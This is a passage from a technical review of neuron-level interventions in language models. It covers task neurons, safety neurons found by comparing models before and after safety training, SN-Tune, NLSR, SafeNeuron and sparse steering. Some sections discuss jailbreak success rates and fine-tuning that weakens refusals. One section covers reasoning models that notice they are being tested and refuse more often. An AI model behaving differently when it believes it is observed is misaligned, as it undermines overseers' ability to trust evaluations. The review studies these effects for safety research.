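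| Chosen by Dai and colleagues' method | 12.8% | 6.0% |
| Random | Opposite effect | 0.7% |

On commonsense questions, the mixture lowered accuracy from 56 to about 28 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. Applied in the opposite direction, it raised accuracy to only about 61 percent.

The second row best shows the problem with ranking neurons by absolute value. Zeroing 100 neurons made the model more accurate, and doubling them did at least as much harm as zeroing the helpful neurons. Ranking by absolute value can easily put harmful and helpful neurons in the same set. The sign also depends on the task, because neurons that improved commonsense answers could make sentiment classification worse, and vice versa.

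Li and colleagues compare this to biological systems in which opposing groups of neurons work together, and they take the success of the mixture as support. This support is weak because they tried eleven ratios of good to bad neurons, from all good to all bad in steps of 10 percent, and reported the best result, which could hardly be worse than using only good or only bad neurons. When they allowed the same search for Chen and colleagues' method, its figures rose to 35.4 and 11.8 percent.

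It's also unclear how much of the effect is specific to each task. Changing 100 neurons that had been selected for several tasks could degrade Llama-2-7B's accuracy by 38.5 percent or improve it by 11.2 percent. In Baichuan 2-7B, changing these common neurons degraded accuracy by 53.0 percent, almost as much as the 54.2 percent from changing each task's own selection. The common neurons may largely serve the multiple-choice format, as Chen and colleagues' did. But in the larger Llama-2-13B, changing them degraded accuracy by 14.5 percent, compared with 33.0 percent for the task's own neurons.

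### A separate factor for each neuron

*From Heads to Neurons* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2026) scales each neuron by its own factor, learned by training on the task, instead of doubling or zeroing all neurons in a set. The experiments used LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, two models that process images as well as text, on four tasks: answering questions about an image, reading text in it, captioning it and finding the text that matches it.

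Wang and colleagues choose the neurons without gradients. They first find the attention heads that matter most for a task by replacing each head's output with the average of the other heads. They then compute how much each feed-forward neuron adds directly to the logits of the correct answer $y$:

$$c_j = a_j\,(d_j \cdot u_y),$$

where $u_y$ is the normalised average of the output-matrix vectors for the answer's tokens. A neuron scores highly if this contribution falls when they disturb the important heads. The idea is to find neurons that pass on what those heads have gathered. The score includes only the direct contribution to the logits, so it can overlook a neuron that works through other neurons in later layers.

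Zeroing the top 1 percent of neurons in LLaVA lowered performance by 18.4 percent on average, compared with 1.2 percent for random neurons and 5.3 percent when the score ignored the attention heads. On image questions the drop was 27.3 percent, against 20.8 for Chen and colleagues' gradient method. Selecting neurons with an entropy score like Tang and colleagues' lowered performance by only 3.6 percent on average. The baseline results may be unreliable, because three of them have identical results for reading text in both models, which looks like a copying error.

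For the second stage, Wang and colleagues keep only the group of neurons with the largest effect on the task, and multiply each activation by a factor $\lambda_j$. They learn the factors from 2,000 images by minimising

$$L_{\text{task}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{original}}\,\|\,p_{\lambda}),$$

while all the model's own weights stay frozen. The second term penalises factors that move the model's predictions far from the original ones.

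This approach also accounts for the sign of each neuron's effect. At $\lambda_j = 1$, the derivative of the task loss with respect to $\lambda_j$ is $a_j\,\partial L/\partial a_j$, which is Leng and Xiong's score without the absolute value. The first training step therefore strengthens neurons that seem to help and weakens those that seem to hinder. Training recomputes the gradient after each step, so later steps can correct a poor first estimate.

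| Average score over four tasks | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 57.2 | 62.6 |
| Chosen neurons doubled | 57.7 | 62.9 |
| Chosen neurons, best common factor | 58.7 | 63.1 |
| Random neurons, learned factors | 57.2 | 62.5 |
| Chosen neurons, learned factors without the KL term | 57.8 | 62.8 |
| Chosen neurons, learned factors with the KL term | 59.5 | 64.0 |

The gains are modest, at 2.2 and 1.4 points, but learning factors for random neurons gave none. Without the KL term, most of the improvement disappears, and a single common factor does better than the learned ones. The term probably keeps the factors from overfitting the 2,000 images. It limits drift only on examples of the task itself, so it doesn't guarantee that other abilities survive. The comparison tests each set of factors on the task it came from. On new datasets for the same tasks, the unchanged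 factors raised LLaVA's average from 51.0 to 51.5, and relearning them on a fifth of the new data raised it to 52.6.

Wang and colleagues also compared neurons important for one task with neurons shared by several tasks. Zeroing shared neurons usually did more damage, especially when one of the tasks was answering image questions. This result and the common neurons in Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that the neurons that change a task most are often ones that other tasks use too, so choosing them for a small intervention may also affect those other tasks.

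## Safety neurons: selection by comparing a model before and after safety training

A gradient score needs a loss, which usually comes from comparing the model's output with a correct answer. But there is no single correct way to word a refusal, and an answer can begin harmlessly and turn dangerous twenty words later. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, therefore compared the same model before and after safety training and looked for the neurons whose activations had changed most. (This is a different team from Chen, Dejl and Toni, who developed the multiple-choice method.) A revised version of *Finding Safety Neurons* appeared at NeurIPS 2025 as *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*. The detailed figures below are from the 2024 version, which tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B.

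### Two versions of one model

Chen and colleagues first trained each base model to follow instructions, using supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 110,000 conversations. They then trained the SFT model with direct preference optimisation (DPO) on about 42,500 pairs of answers in which one answer was less harmful than the other. DPO makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

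In both stages they left the original weights alone and trained only one factor $\ell_j$ per neuron:

$$a_j \to \ell_j\, a_j.$$

For Llama-2-7B this means 352,256 trained numbers, about 0.005 percent of the model's parameters. Every neuron keeps its input weights and its output vector $d_j$, so it makes sense to compare the same neuron in the two models. Ordinary fine-tuning also changes these vectors, and Chen and colleagues say they don't know how this would affect their results. The design also limits what the search can find, because the attention weights never change and all the effects of the safety training have to pass through feed-forward neurons.

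### The change score

The SFT model first answers 200 prompts. Both models then read the same prompts followed by the SFT model's answers, so a difference in activation can't come from a difference in wording. Over all $T$ generated tokens, about 40,000 in total, the selection score is the root mean square of the difference:

$$S_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(a_j^{\text{SFT}}(t) - a_j^{\text{DPO}}(t)\big)^2}.$$

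Suppose a neuron has activations of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.6 on three tokens in the SFT model, and 1.3, 0.2 and 0.2 in the DPO model. The differences (DPO minus SFT) are 0.3, 0 and −0.4, and the score is 0.29. The average difference is only −0.03 because the changes nearly cancel out. Squaring the differences loses the direction of the change, which was a problem for Leng and Xiong's score but isn't one here, because the intervention copies the DPO model's actual activations.

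Like other scores based only on activations, this one does not measure how much a neuron affects the output, so a neuron can rank highly even if its change makes no difference to the answer. In Llama-2-7B, only 876 neurons scored above 0.1. Chen and colleagues selected the 20,000 highest-ranked neurons in each model, which put the cutoff at around 0.035.

### Patching every token

Most activation patching changes one forward pass and looks at the next token. Chen and colleagues extended it to whole answers by repeating four steps:

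1. Run the DPO model on the current text and store the activations of the selected neurons.
2. Run the SFT model on the same text, but replace the activations of those neurons with the stored values.
3. Append the token that the patched SFT model ranks highest.
4. Go back to the first step with the longer text.

The patched model generates all the text. At each step, the DPO model runs on the text generated so far and supplies its own activations at that point.

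Chen and colleagues rated the answers with a cost model, which gives safer answers lower cost scores. These scores correlated at −0.77 with GPT-4's harmlessness ratings. They tested 200 prompts from each of four safety benchmarks. The table gives the cost scores on BeaverTails, one of the four, and the share of the gap between the SFT and DPO models that patching closed, calculated from the published scores.

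| Model | Neurons patched | Cost: SFT | Cost: patched | Cost: DPO | Gap closed | Gap closed on the other three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.7% | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% | 80–104% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.4% | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% | 74–87% |
| Gemma-7B | 2.9% | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% | 67–77% |

The paper reports that patching about 5 percent of neurons restores over 90 percent of safety performance. Measured as the share of the gap closed, this holds in three of the twelve cases, and the average is 84 percent. The 90 percent figure may come from dividing the patched model's cost by the DPO model's, which gives 93 to 102 percent on BeaverTails. But by that measure, the SFT version of Gemma already had 60 percent of the DPO model's safety before patching. The 2025 version also reports over 90 percent, across several benchmarks. Even 84 percent is a large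 effect for so few neurons, and patching also worked on the base models. It lowered the base Llama model's cost on BeaverTails from 2.2 to −7.2, although that model had no instruction training.

The 2024 version checked general ability by measuring perplexity on Wikitext-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Patching raised perplexity by at most 0.1 in the SFT models and by 0.2 to 0.5 in the base models. This is a rather easy test, because full DPO training had raised perplexity by only 0.1 to 0.4, leaving little degradation for patching to transfer, and because perplexity on encyclopedia text is weak evidence of how well a model reasons or follows instructions. The 2025 version claims more broadly that patching doesn't affect general ability.

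### What the controls rule out

Chen and colleagues patched random neurons, with the same number in each layer as in the selected set, and found no effect on safety. They also patched sets of 20,000 neurons from further down the ranking, and the effect shrank quickly. When they repeated the training with five random seeds, the selected sets overlapped by more than 95 percent, so the selection depends little on the seed.

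The random control is weak here too, because most neurons outside the top 20,000 have a change score below 0.035, so patching them barely changes their activations. Changing random neurons by as much as the selected ones would show whether the safety gain depends on these particular neurons or whether other disturbances of the same size also make the model refuse more.

The experiment does show that the small changes in the other 95 percent of neurons contribute little, which wasn't obvious, since hundreds of thousands of small changes can add up. It is less clear what the selected neurons do. Chen and colleagues looked at which words the top neurons' output vectors make more likely and found food words, conjunctions and closing brackets, but nothing related to safety. They say they identified which neurons affect safety, but not how they do so.

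### The cost of a second model

Patching needs the DPO model's activations at every token, so two models have to process each answer. Anyone who has the DPO model could use it instead, so the procedure is a tool for measuring what safety training changed. Chen and colleagues list the need for an aligned model as a limitation.

Since the SFT and DPO models differ only in the factors $\ell_j$, one could copy the DPO model's factors for the 20,000 neurons into the SFT model and leave the rest unchanged. This permanent sparse edit would take less compute than patching because it needs only one model at inference. The edited model might be less safe than the patched one, because the stored activations used for patching also reflect changes in earlier layers of the DPO model, including changes to unselected neurons. Other researchers scale safety-related neurons directly, without a second model.

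Chen and colleagues also used the neurons without changing them, by training a simple classifier to predict from 1,500 activations at the end of a prompt whether the model's answer would be harmful. Trained on BeaverTails, the classifier averaged 79.4 percent accuracy on the other benchmarks. A system could use its predictions to decline before generating anything, but with about one prediction in five wrong, it would also refuse to answer many harmless questions.

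### Why safety and helpfulness interfere

Safety training often makes a model less helpful, an effect known as the alignment tax. To look for its cause, Chen and colleagues trained more models on other kinds of preference data, including helpfulness, reasoning and information extraction, and computed the change scores for each. In Llama-2-7B, the rankings for safety and helpfulness were highly correlated, while those for the other abilities were much less correlated with either. The safety and helpfulness sets shared around 15,000 neurons, whereas two random sets of 20,000 would share only about 1,100 in Llama.

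They then exchanged the activations of the shared neurons between a model trained for safety and one trained for helpfulness. A second scoring model rated helpfulness, and its scale isn't comparable with that of the first scoring model.

| Change in cost / change in helpfulness | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model with the helpfulness model's activations | +9.7 / +9.3 | +7.4 / +7.3 | +2.8 / +2.1 |
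| Helpfulness model with the safety model's activations | −12.9 / −3.5 | −11.9 / −1.1 | −8.3 / −2.9 |

In all three models, the helpfulness activations made answers more helpful and less safe, and the safety activations did the opposite. Chen and colleagues conclude that the alignment tax arises because the two goals require different activation patterns in the same neurons.

The experiment supports a narrower claim, because it measured both helpfulness and safety on BeaverTails, whose questions are meant to provoke unsafe answers. A more helpful answer to such a question is almost by definition less safe, so some trade-off would appear whatever happened inside the network. The result would explain why safety training makes a model worse at harmless tasks only if the same exchange also reduced helpfulness on harmless questions.

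The overlap still matters for anyone who wants to edit one quality and keep the other. If three quarters of the neurons affect both, choosing the right neurons isn't enough, and the difference has to come from the values they take. One option would be to change them only on prompts that look harmful, which would make the intervention depend on a classifier like the one above. Another would be to edit only the 5,000 or so safety neurons that aren't shared, but the exchange experiment doesn't show how much safety they could provide by themselves.

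### Retraining only the safety neurons

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, change the weights instead, so no second model has to run alongside. They use the word "neuron" for a single row or column of any weight matrix, including those in attention. A neuron counts as a safety neuron if removing it would change its layer's output by more than a threshold on every query in a set of harmful ones. For a feed-forward neuron, that change has the length

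$$\|a_j d_j\| = |a_j|\,\|d_j\|.$$

The score therefore measures how much a neuron adds to the hidden state while the model reads a harmful query, whether or not the neuron is related to refusal. The basic version does not compare harmful queries with harmless ones, so it can also select neurons that contribute strongly to all text.

By this definition, safety neurons make up less than 1 percent of the parameters, and in Llama-2-7B-Chat 77 percent of them are in attention. Chen and colleagues couldn't have found the ones in attention, because their training never changed the attention weights. The two teams use "safety neurons" for different kinds of object, so their percentages don't contradict each other.

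Zhao and colleagues also compared the safety neurons for five languages, including English and Thai, and found that they typically overlapped by less than 30 percent. They suggest that this is why safety training in English doesn't protect a model well in other languages. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), however, reports a very small set of neurons that regulates safety across languages. Both findings can be true, since a small overlap may still contain the most important neurons.

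Their method, SN-Tune, trains only the safety neurons and sets the gradients of all other weights to zero. It trains once on each of just 50 documents in which the model refuses a harmful question. The table shows how often attempts to elicit harmful answers succeed, averaged over plain requests and three kinds of jailbreak, and the average accuracy on three tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Harmful answers | Accuracy |
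|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 93.5% → 3.0% | 48.8% → 50.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 65.5% → 2.0% | 67.4% → 70.6% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 70.8% → 4.5% | 58.3% → 59.0% |

The paper reports Llama's accuracy after training as 68.4, but its three test results average 70.6. Training with SN-Tune took two to four minutes, compared with 23 to 43 minutes for a competing method that reduced harmful answers to between 3.0 and 10.0 percent. On base models, SN-Tune reduced harmful answers from nearly 100 percent to between 5.3 and 13.8 percent.

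These effects are very large for so little training. Zhao and colleagues used a learning rate of one millionth and at most 50 update steps, so an optimiser such as Adam would move each weight by roughly 0.00005 at most. Typical weights in these models are a few hundred times larger. Llama's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, also rose from 63.2 to 69.6 percent, which is hard to explain by training on 50 examples of refusals.

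An independent test found almost no benefit from SN-Tune. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeNeuron*, applied it to a range of newer models and counted harmful answers to 313 malicious prompts. The count went from 60 to 59 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 66 to 65 in the 3B version and from 14 to 16 in the 7B version. Ordinary DPO lowered the count to 5 in both the 1.5B and 3B versions, so a large reduction was possible in those models.

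The discrepancy may come from the choice of models and training data, or from numerical precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.0001. Rounding would erase updates of a millionth unless the software also kept a more precise copy of the weights. The original result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Zhao and colleagues also tried to protect safety against later fine-tuning, which can weaken refusals even if the new data are harmless. They suspect this happens because some safety neurons are also "foundation neurons", which the model uses for general tasks, so fine-tuning changes them. A robust variant of SN-Tune trains only the safety neurons that aren't foundation neurons. After subsequent fine-tuning on GSM8K, the share of harmful answers was 26 percent instead of 41 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 41 instead of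 79 in Mistral-7B-Instruct. Much of the damage remained, so the overlap may not be the only cause.

### Restoring safety after fine-tuning

*NLSR* (Yi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) repairs the model after fine-tuning instead of preparing it beforehand. It is meant for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which may contain harmful examples. The repair needs no further training, but it does need a reference model safer than the one the company started from.

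They build this reference by extrapolation. Let $W_0$ be the LoRA weights after supervised fine-tuning and $W_a$ those after preference training for safety. The reference weights go further in the same direction:

$$W_e = W_a + \beta\,(W_a - W_0).$$

If a weight was 0.10 after the first stage and 0.14 after the second, $\beta = 0.5$ gives 0.16. To find the parts of $W_e$ that matter most for safe answers, Yi and colleagues then approximate each weight matrix by a simpler one that gives nearly the same output on safety data, and select the largest 20 percent of the entries. These "neurons" are in effect individual entries of the LoRA matrices.

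After fine-tuning, they compare the selected entries $W'_t$ of the customer's model with those of the reference, layer by layer, using the cosine similarity

$$\frac{\langle W'_e, W'_t\rangle}{\|W'_e\|\,\|W'_t\|}.$$

Low similarity suggests that fine-tuning has damaged the safety entries in that layer. The method ranks the layers by similarity and randomly chooses which ones to repair, with probabilities that depend on rank. In the chosen layers, it overwrites the selected entries with the reference values and keeps the rest of what the model learned from the customer's data.

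The table shows results for Llama-3-8B. The sentiment figures are averages over training sets with different proportions of harmful examples.

| Fine-tuning task | Harmful answers: unrepaired → repaired | Task accuracy: unrepaired → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 61.1% → 22.8% | 94.8% → 95.1% |
| News topics (AGNEWS) | 55.7% → 19.7% | 88.8% → 87.8% |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 53.2% → 15.4% | 51.0% → 55.6% |

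SafeLoRA, an earlier repair method that corrects whole layers, left 53.1 percent of answers harmful on the sentiment task. It also reduced accuracy on GSM8K to 27.2 percent, so NLSR's finer selection seems to preserve the task much better. But part of NLSR's advantage could come from the extrapolated reference, since a safer source of weights should help whichever entries the method copies.

How well the repair works depends heavily on the original safety training method. It reduced harmful answers to about 20 percent or less in models aligned by DPO or by KTO, another preference method, but only from 53.3 to 46.6 percent in a model aligned by supervised fine-tuning alone. Yi and colleagues infer that supervised fine-tuning builds weaker safety into the selected entries, so copying them back can't restore much.

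The exact selection score may matter less. Yi and colleagues compared their score with two established ways of ranking weights, and the three methods largely agreed on which layers fine-tuning had damaged, with similarities often above 0.9.

### Spreading safety more widely

Refusals that depend on a small part of a network are fragile, because damage to that part can disable them while leaving the model's other abilities intact. SN-Tune strengthens the neurons that refusals already depend on, so even if it works, it does not reduce this dependence. Wang and colleagues propose SafeNeuron, which tries to build safety into the rest of the network.

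It first selects feed-forward neurons that are more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones, measuring the difference relative to either the neuron's own variation or the other neurons in its layer. It then freezes these neurons and trains all other parameters with DPO on safe and unsafe answers. The selection can include neurons that respond to a topic such as violence and play no part in refusing, but selecting a few unnecessary neurons matters less here because the method only freezes them.

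With ordinary prompts, SafeNeuron and plain DPO both reduced harmful answers to almost none in most of the models. They differed in a stress test that measures how much refusals still depend on the selected neurons. The table gives the number of harmful answers out of 313 in that test, and accuracy on GSM8K.

| Model | Stress test: DPO | Stress test: SafeNeuron | GSM8K: DPO | GSM8K: SafeNeuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
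| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 183 | 78.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 255 | 56 | 82.3% | 81.1% |
| Llama 8B | 142 | 54 | 78.7% | 77.9% |
| Llama 3B | 22 | 20 | 72.8% | 72.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 23 | 23 | 31.0% | 31.9% |

Freezing helped a great deal in two models and moderately in one, while plain DPO did about as well in the other two. The reason for these differences is unclear, but model size alone doesn't explain them, since the 3B Llama model was already robust after plain DPO and the much larger Qwen2.5-14B wasn't.

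Wang and colleagues also repeated the cycle of selecting, freezing and training on Qwen2.5-7B. Harmful answers in the stress test fell from 183 after the first round to 169 after the second and 158 after the third, about half of all prompts. The number of neurons that met the selection criteria rose from 3,717 in the original model to 5,218, which fits the idea that safety had spread. GSM8K accuracy fell from 73.6 to 69.0 percent over the three rounds, while plain DPO raised it to 78.0 percent, 9 points higher. Wang and colleagues call general performance "stable", which is true of their other tests but not of GSM8K, where the drop over the three rounds is almost four times the standard error of a single result.

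Freezing may have only partly succeeded because a frozen neuron still takes part in every refusal during training, even though its weights stay fixed. The other neurons never have to produce a refusal without it, so the training loss can become low while the model still relies on it. Switching off some of the selected neurons at random during training would more directly make the rest of the network learn to refuse without them.

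SafeNeuron's three capability tests and those used by Zhao and colleagues do not measure whether the trained models refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous. A model that became generally more cautious would do well on the safety measures and could still answer every mathematics question. Evaluations of such methods should test for this side effect, because safety and helpfulness neurons overlap.

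### Awareness of being tested

These safety scores all come from tests, so they are informative only if models behave the same way in ordinary use. Some reasoning models remark, in the chain of thought they write before answering, that a prompt looks like a test, and earlier studies found that they refuse more often when they make this remark. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal Through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this stated awareness can be changed separately from refusal.

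Spoken awareness can be partly separated from refusal. In QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, neurons associated with spoken awareness also contribute directly to refusal, so an intervention that suppresses the remarks makes the model refuse less often. The loss of the remarks themselves accounts for only 4 to 10 percent of that decrease. When Feng and colleagues preserved the neurons' contribution to refusal, about half of the lost refusals returned and the remarks stayed rare.

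In this model, at least, about half of the drop in refusals from suppressing test awareness occurs because the intervention also weakens refusal directly. The other half is unexplained, and some of it may still come from an awareness of being tested that the model doesn't put into words. The drop in the earlier experiments therefore doesn't by itself show that a model had refused because it believed someone was testing it.

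## Steering with a few dozen neurons instead of a whole vector

Chen and colleagues found safety neurons by comparing two versions of a model on the same text. A researcher can also compare how one model responds to prompts that reveal a task and prompts that don't. If a prompt contains only the word "Ecuador", the model can't tell whether to name the capital, translate the word or do something else. After ten examples that pair countries with their capitals, it answers "Quito". Ernst and colleagues looked for small sets of attention-head neurons that produce this answer without the examples. They call the method Distributed Sparse Interventions, or DSI.

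The model can already produce the capitals, so the intervention only has to select the task. This is easier than adding a new fact or making a model safer, which helps explain why so few neurons can be enough.

### How the method chooses neurons

For each task, the search starts from 100 prompts with ten examples and 100 prompts with none. The difference in neuron $j$'s average activation at the last token is

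$$\Delta_j = \bar a_j^{\,\text{10 examples}} - \bar a_j^{\,\text{no examples}}.$$

The intervention adds a multiple of this difference, $a_j \to a_j + s_j\Delta_j$. The factor $s_j$ is zero for every neuron outside the chosen set. If a neuron's activation averages 0.2 without examples and 0.8 with them, $s_j = 1$ adds 0.6 and $s_j = 2$ adds 1.2.

The first selection uses a first-order score like Leng and Xiong's, but keeps the sign. Each neuron's score is $\Delta_j$ times the average gradient of the correct answer's logit, and the $n$ neurons with the highest scores start with $s_j = 1$.

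The gradient is modified because ordinary gradients in deep networks can be erratic. For example, SiLU has zero slope at its minimum near −1.28, so the ordinary gradient there predicts that changing the input would have no effect, yet adding 4 to the input would raise the output by 2.8. The modified gradient treats the ratio of output to input, 0.22 at this point, as a constant and predicts a rise of 0.9. This is still too low, but the neuron no longer looks irrelevant. Similar rules hold the normalisation factors constant and halve the gradient wherever the network multiplies two activations, since both factors would otherwise get full credit for the same product.

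The last step searches for better factors. With $F(s)$ as the average logit of the correct answer over the prompts without examples, the problem is

$$\max_s F(s) \quad \text{with at most } n \text{ non-zero entries in } s.$$

Trying every set is impossible, because there are more than $10^{241}$ ways to choose 64 of the 147,456 attention-head neurons in Qwen 3 (8B). In simplified form, the algorithm repeats the update

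$$s \leftarrow \text{top}_n\big(s + \gamma\,\nabla F(s)\big),$$

where $\gamma$ is a step size and $\text{top}_n$ keeps the $n$ entries with the largest absolute values and sets the others to zero. A neuron can therefore enter or leave the set at any step. The search runs for up to 50 steps from each of ten starting points.

### Why one ranking isn't enough

The first-order score assumes that each neuron's effect is proportional to the change and independent of the other neurons. Ernst and colleagues tested both assumptions in Llama 3.2 (3B) on English-to-French translation, using the 16 neurons with the highest scores. Some neurons lowered the correct logit, and the logit didn't rise in proportion to the strength of the intervention. When they changed two neurons together, the best result sometimes required a different strength for each, so using one strength for the whole set can lose some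 of the effect.

Their appendix gives a small example of an interaction. An activation $a_1$ is copied to $a_2$ and $a_3$, and the output is the product $a_2a_3$. If $a_1 = 1$, the output is also 1.

| Intervention | Output | Gain | Gain predicted by the initial gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to $a_1$ | 2 × 2 = 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Add 2 to $a_2$ | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 4 × 2 = 8 | 7 | 4 |

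The joint gain exceeds the sum of the separate gains because a change to $a_1$ also increases the number that multiplies the enlarged $a_2$. If the algorithm adds 2 to $a_2$ first and then recomputes the gradient for $a_1$, the predicted joint gain rises from 4 to 6.

Two neurons can also add less together than their separate effects suggest. Suppose A and B both push the hidden state in the same direction and change the correct logit by $4u - u^2$, where $u = s_A + s_B$, while C adds $3s_C$. The initial slopes are 4, 4 and 3, so ranking the neurons once by slope selects A and B. Setting each to 1 adds 4 to the logit, whereas A and C would add 6. At $s = (1, 1, 0)$ the slopes are 0, 0 and 3, and a gradient update with $\gamma = 0.4$ gives $(1, 1, 1.2)$. Keeping the two largest entries then replaces either A or B with C.

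In the real models, many neurons in the final sets were not among those with the highest initial scores. The total strength of the intervention was not consistently higher than in the first-order version, so greater strength alone doesn't explain why the refined sets work better.

### Results on twelve tasks

The tests covered 12 tasks in three instruction-tuned models. In the six "extractive" tasks, the answer is one of the words in the prompt, such as the fruit in "date, penguin, reindeer". In the six "abstractive" tasks, the model has to produce a word that isn't in the prompt, such as a capital, a French translation or a past tense. The search for neurons used half of each dataset and the test used the other half, so the chosen neurons had to work for countries or words that the search hadn't used.

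The dense comparison is the function vector method of Todd and colleagues (2024), which averages the outputs of the attention heads that matter most for a range of tasks and adds the result to the hidden state at one layer. The method doesn't fit Gemma's architecture, which has an extra normalisation step after attention. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with abstractive tasks before the slash and extractive tasks after it.

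| Intervention | Llama 3.2 (3B) | Qwen 3 (8B) | Gemma 3 (4B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 / 28 | 4 / 3 | 1 / 12 |
| Function vector, a third of the way up | 36 / 43 | 16 / 41 | – |
| Function vector, best layer for each task | 57 / 63 | 33 / 43 | – |
| 64 neurons, one ranking, ordinary gradient | 65 / 56 | 59 / 51 | 74 / 78 |
| 64 neurons, one ranking, modified gradient | 66 / 73 | 53 / 65 | 72 / 74 |
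| 64 neurons, full method | 89 / 98 | 87 / 98 | 86 / 96 |
| 2,560 to 4,096 neurons, full method | 90 / 99 | 89 / 99 | 89 / 99 |

Steering 64 neurons worked nearly as well as steering several thousand. The lowest score on any task with 64 neurons was 70 percent, while function vectors failed completely on some tasks. On many tasks 4 to 32 neurons were enough, though smaller sets gave uneven results. In an earlier version of the paper, steering eight neurons gave average scores of 51 to 63 percent on the abstractive tasks, with scores on individual tasks ranging from 12 to 97 percent.

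The repeated search accounts for most of the method's success, scoring 14 to 34 points higher than a single ranking. The modified gradient's contribution is less clear. Ernst and colleagues write that it helps consistently, but at 64 neurons it improved the single ranking in only three of six comparisons and made it slightly or moderately worse in the others. It may still give the search a better starting point, and running the full method with an ordinary gradient could test this.

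The comparison with function vectors doesn't isolate the effect of sparsity, because DSI optimises its factors on prompts with known answers, whereas a function vector is an untrained average. A dense vector trained on the same objective would be a better baseline. The single ranking is a fairer comparison because it optimises only one common strength. It still beat function vectors at their best layer in three of four cases, and in the fourth when it used the modified gradient.

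The earlier version reports that the chosen neurons often matched or beat a prompt with ten in-context examples. The comparison is uneven, because the prompt gives the model ten answers and the search can use up to 100. Still, the result shows that most of what the examples contribute to these tasks can pass through a small number of neurons at one token.

### One layer or many

Restricting the search to one layer made little difference with 64 or more neurons, but smaller sets worked much better when spread over several layers. But the single layer was always a third of the way up the network, while the unrestricted search mostly chose neurons in the middle and later layers. Some of the advantage may come from access to better layers rather than from spreading the neurons out. Function vectors also improved when the researchers could choose the layer, by 21 points on Llama's abstractive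 tasks.

### Whole answers instead of one word

To test steering on longer texts, Ernst and colleagues used AxBench, a benchmark in which a method has to make the model work a given concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. The concepts are short descriptions of sparse-autoencoder features, such as "references to musical instruments or compositions". They steered Gemma-2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters towards 500 concepts each. For each concept, the search used 72 answers that contained it and 72 that the model had written without steering. They applied the chosen changes at nearly every token.

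In AxBench, a language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a fluent answer that expresses the concept but is unrelated to the instruction gets zero. AxBench therefore partly tests for side effects.

DSI did about as well as recent dense methods when it could change as many neurons as the hidden state has dimensions (2,304 or 3,584). The results were similar with 1,024 neurons, but with 64 they were lower and matched only the less effective dense baselines. Steering a concept in free text apparently takes many more neurons than switching between simple tasks, although the two experiments also differ in their scores and in the positions they change.

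The method chose many of the same neurons for different concepts. It changed 256 neurons for each of 150 concepts that the 9B model had expressed successfully, and 81 neurons appeared in more than 80 percent of these sets. Ernst and colleagues suggest that these 81 neurons coordinate the expression of concepts in general. However, GPT-4o-mini wrote all the answers with the concept and Gemma wrote all those without it, so some of the shared neurons may instead make Gemma write more like GPT-4o-mini. Using answers from a single model for both groups would separate the two explanations.

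The remaining neurons seem to carry some meaning. When the researchers grouped the concepts by how many neurons their sets shared, many groups made sense, such as one about personal struggles and another about scientific measurements and methods. But one group of 14 concepts combined real estate, past-tense verbs, sentence-ending punctuation and cities.

The evidence about side effects is even weaker for the 12 tasks. Each accuracy was measured only on the task for which the neurons were chosen, so it doesn't show how much the same change would disturb ordinary text, or whether a model with its "capital" neurons switched on could still translate when asked. The accuracies also count only the first token of the answer, so a French word that starts correctly and then goes wrong would count as a success. The comparison has no condition with random neurons. A good control would optimise the strengths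 of 64 randomly chosen neurons in the same way, because tuning 64 numbers might improve accuracy even if the neurons were poorly chosen.

### Learning the mask

The idea of searching for the set and the values together is older. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* did this in 2021 for an LSTM, a type of network that processes text one word at a time and was common before transformers. The model had 1,300 hidden units. The method learned both the mask $m$ and the replacement values $b$, with the aim of making the model prefer another word, such as "admires" to "admire" after a plural subject, or "she" to "he" after the name of a profession. It minimised

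$$\frac{p(\text{word the model prefers})}{p(\text{alternative})}$$

under a limit on the number of changed units.

A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so during training the method drew each entry from a distribution that could produce exact zeros as well as values between zero and one. Gradient descent adjusted the distribution's parameters, and the method rounded the mask at the end. Finding the mask this way took half an hour, while a standard trial-and-error method took 3.6 to 5.2 hours and needed more units.

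The paper also measured drift as the average KL divergence from the original model's predictions at all positions, and tried adding it to the loss as a penalty. The arrows in the table show the change when the penalty is added.

| Target and positions changed | Preferences reversed | Units | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verb number, at the subject only | 88.0% → 88.8% | 5.0 → 5.0 | 0.034 → 0.032 |
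| Verb number, at every word | 99.8% → 99.3% | 3.3 → 3.3 | 0.208 → 0.075 |
| Pronoun gender, at the subject only | 98.6% → 95.8% | 7.0 → 5.7 | 0.011 → 0.009 |
| Pronoun gender, at every word | 100% → 100% | 2.7 → 3.3 | 0.104 → 0.075 |

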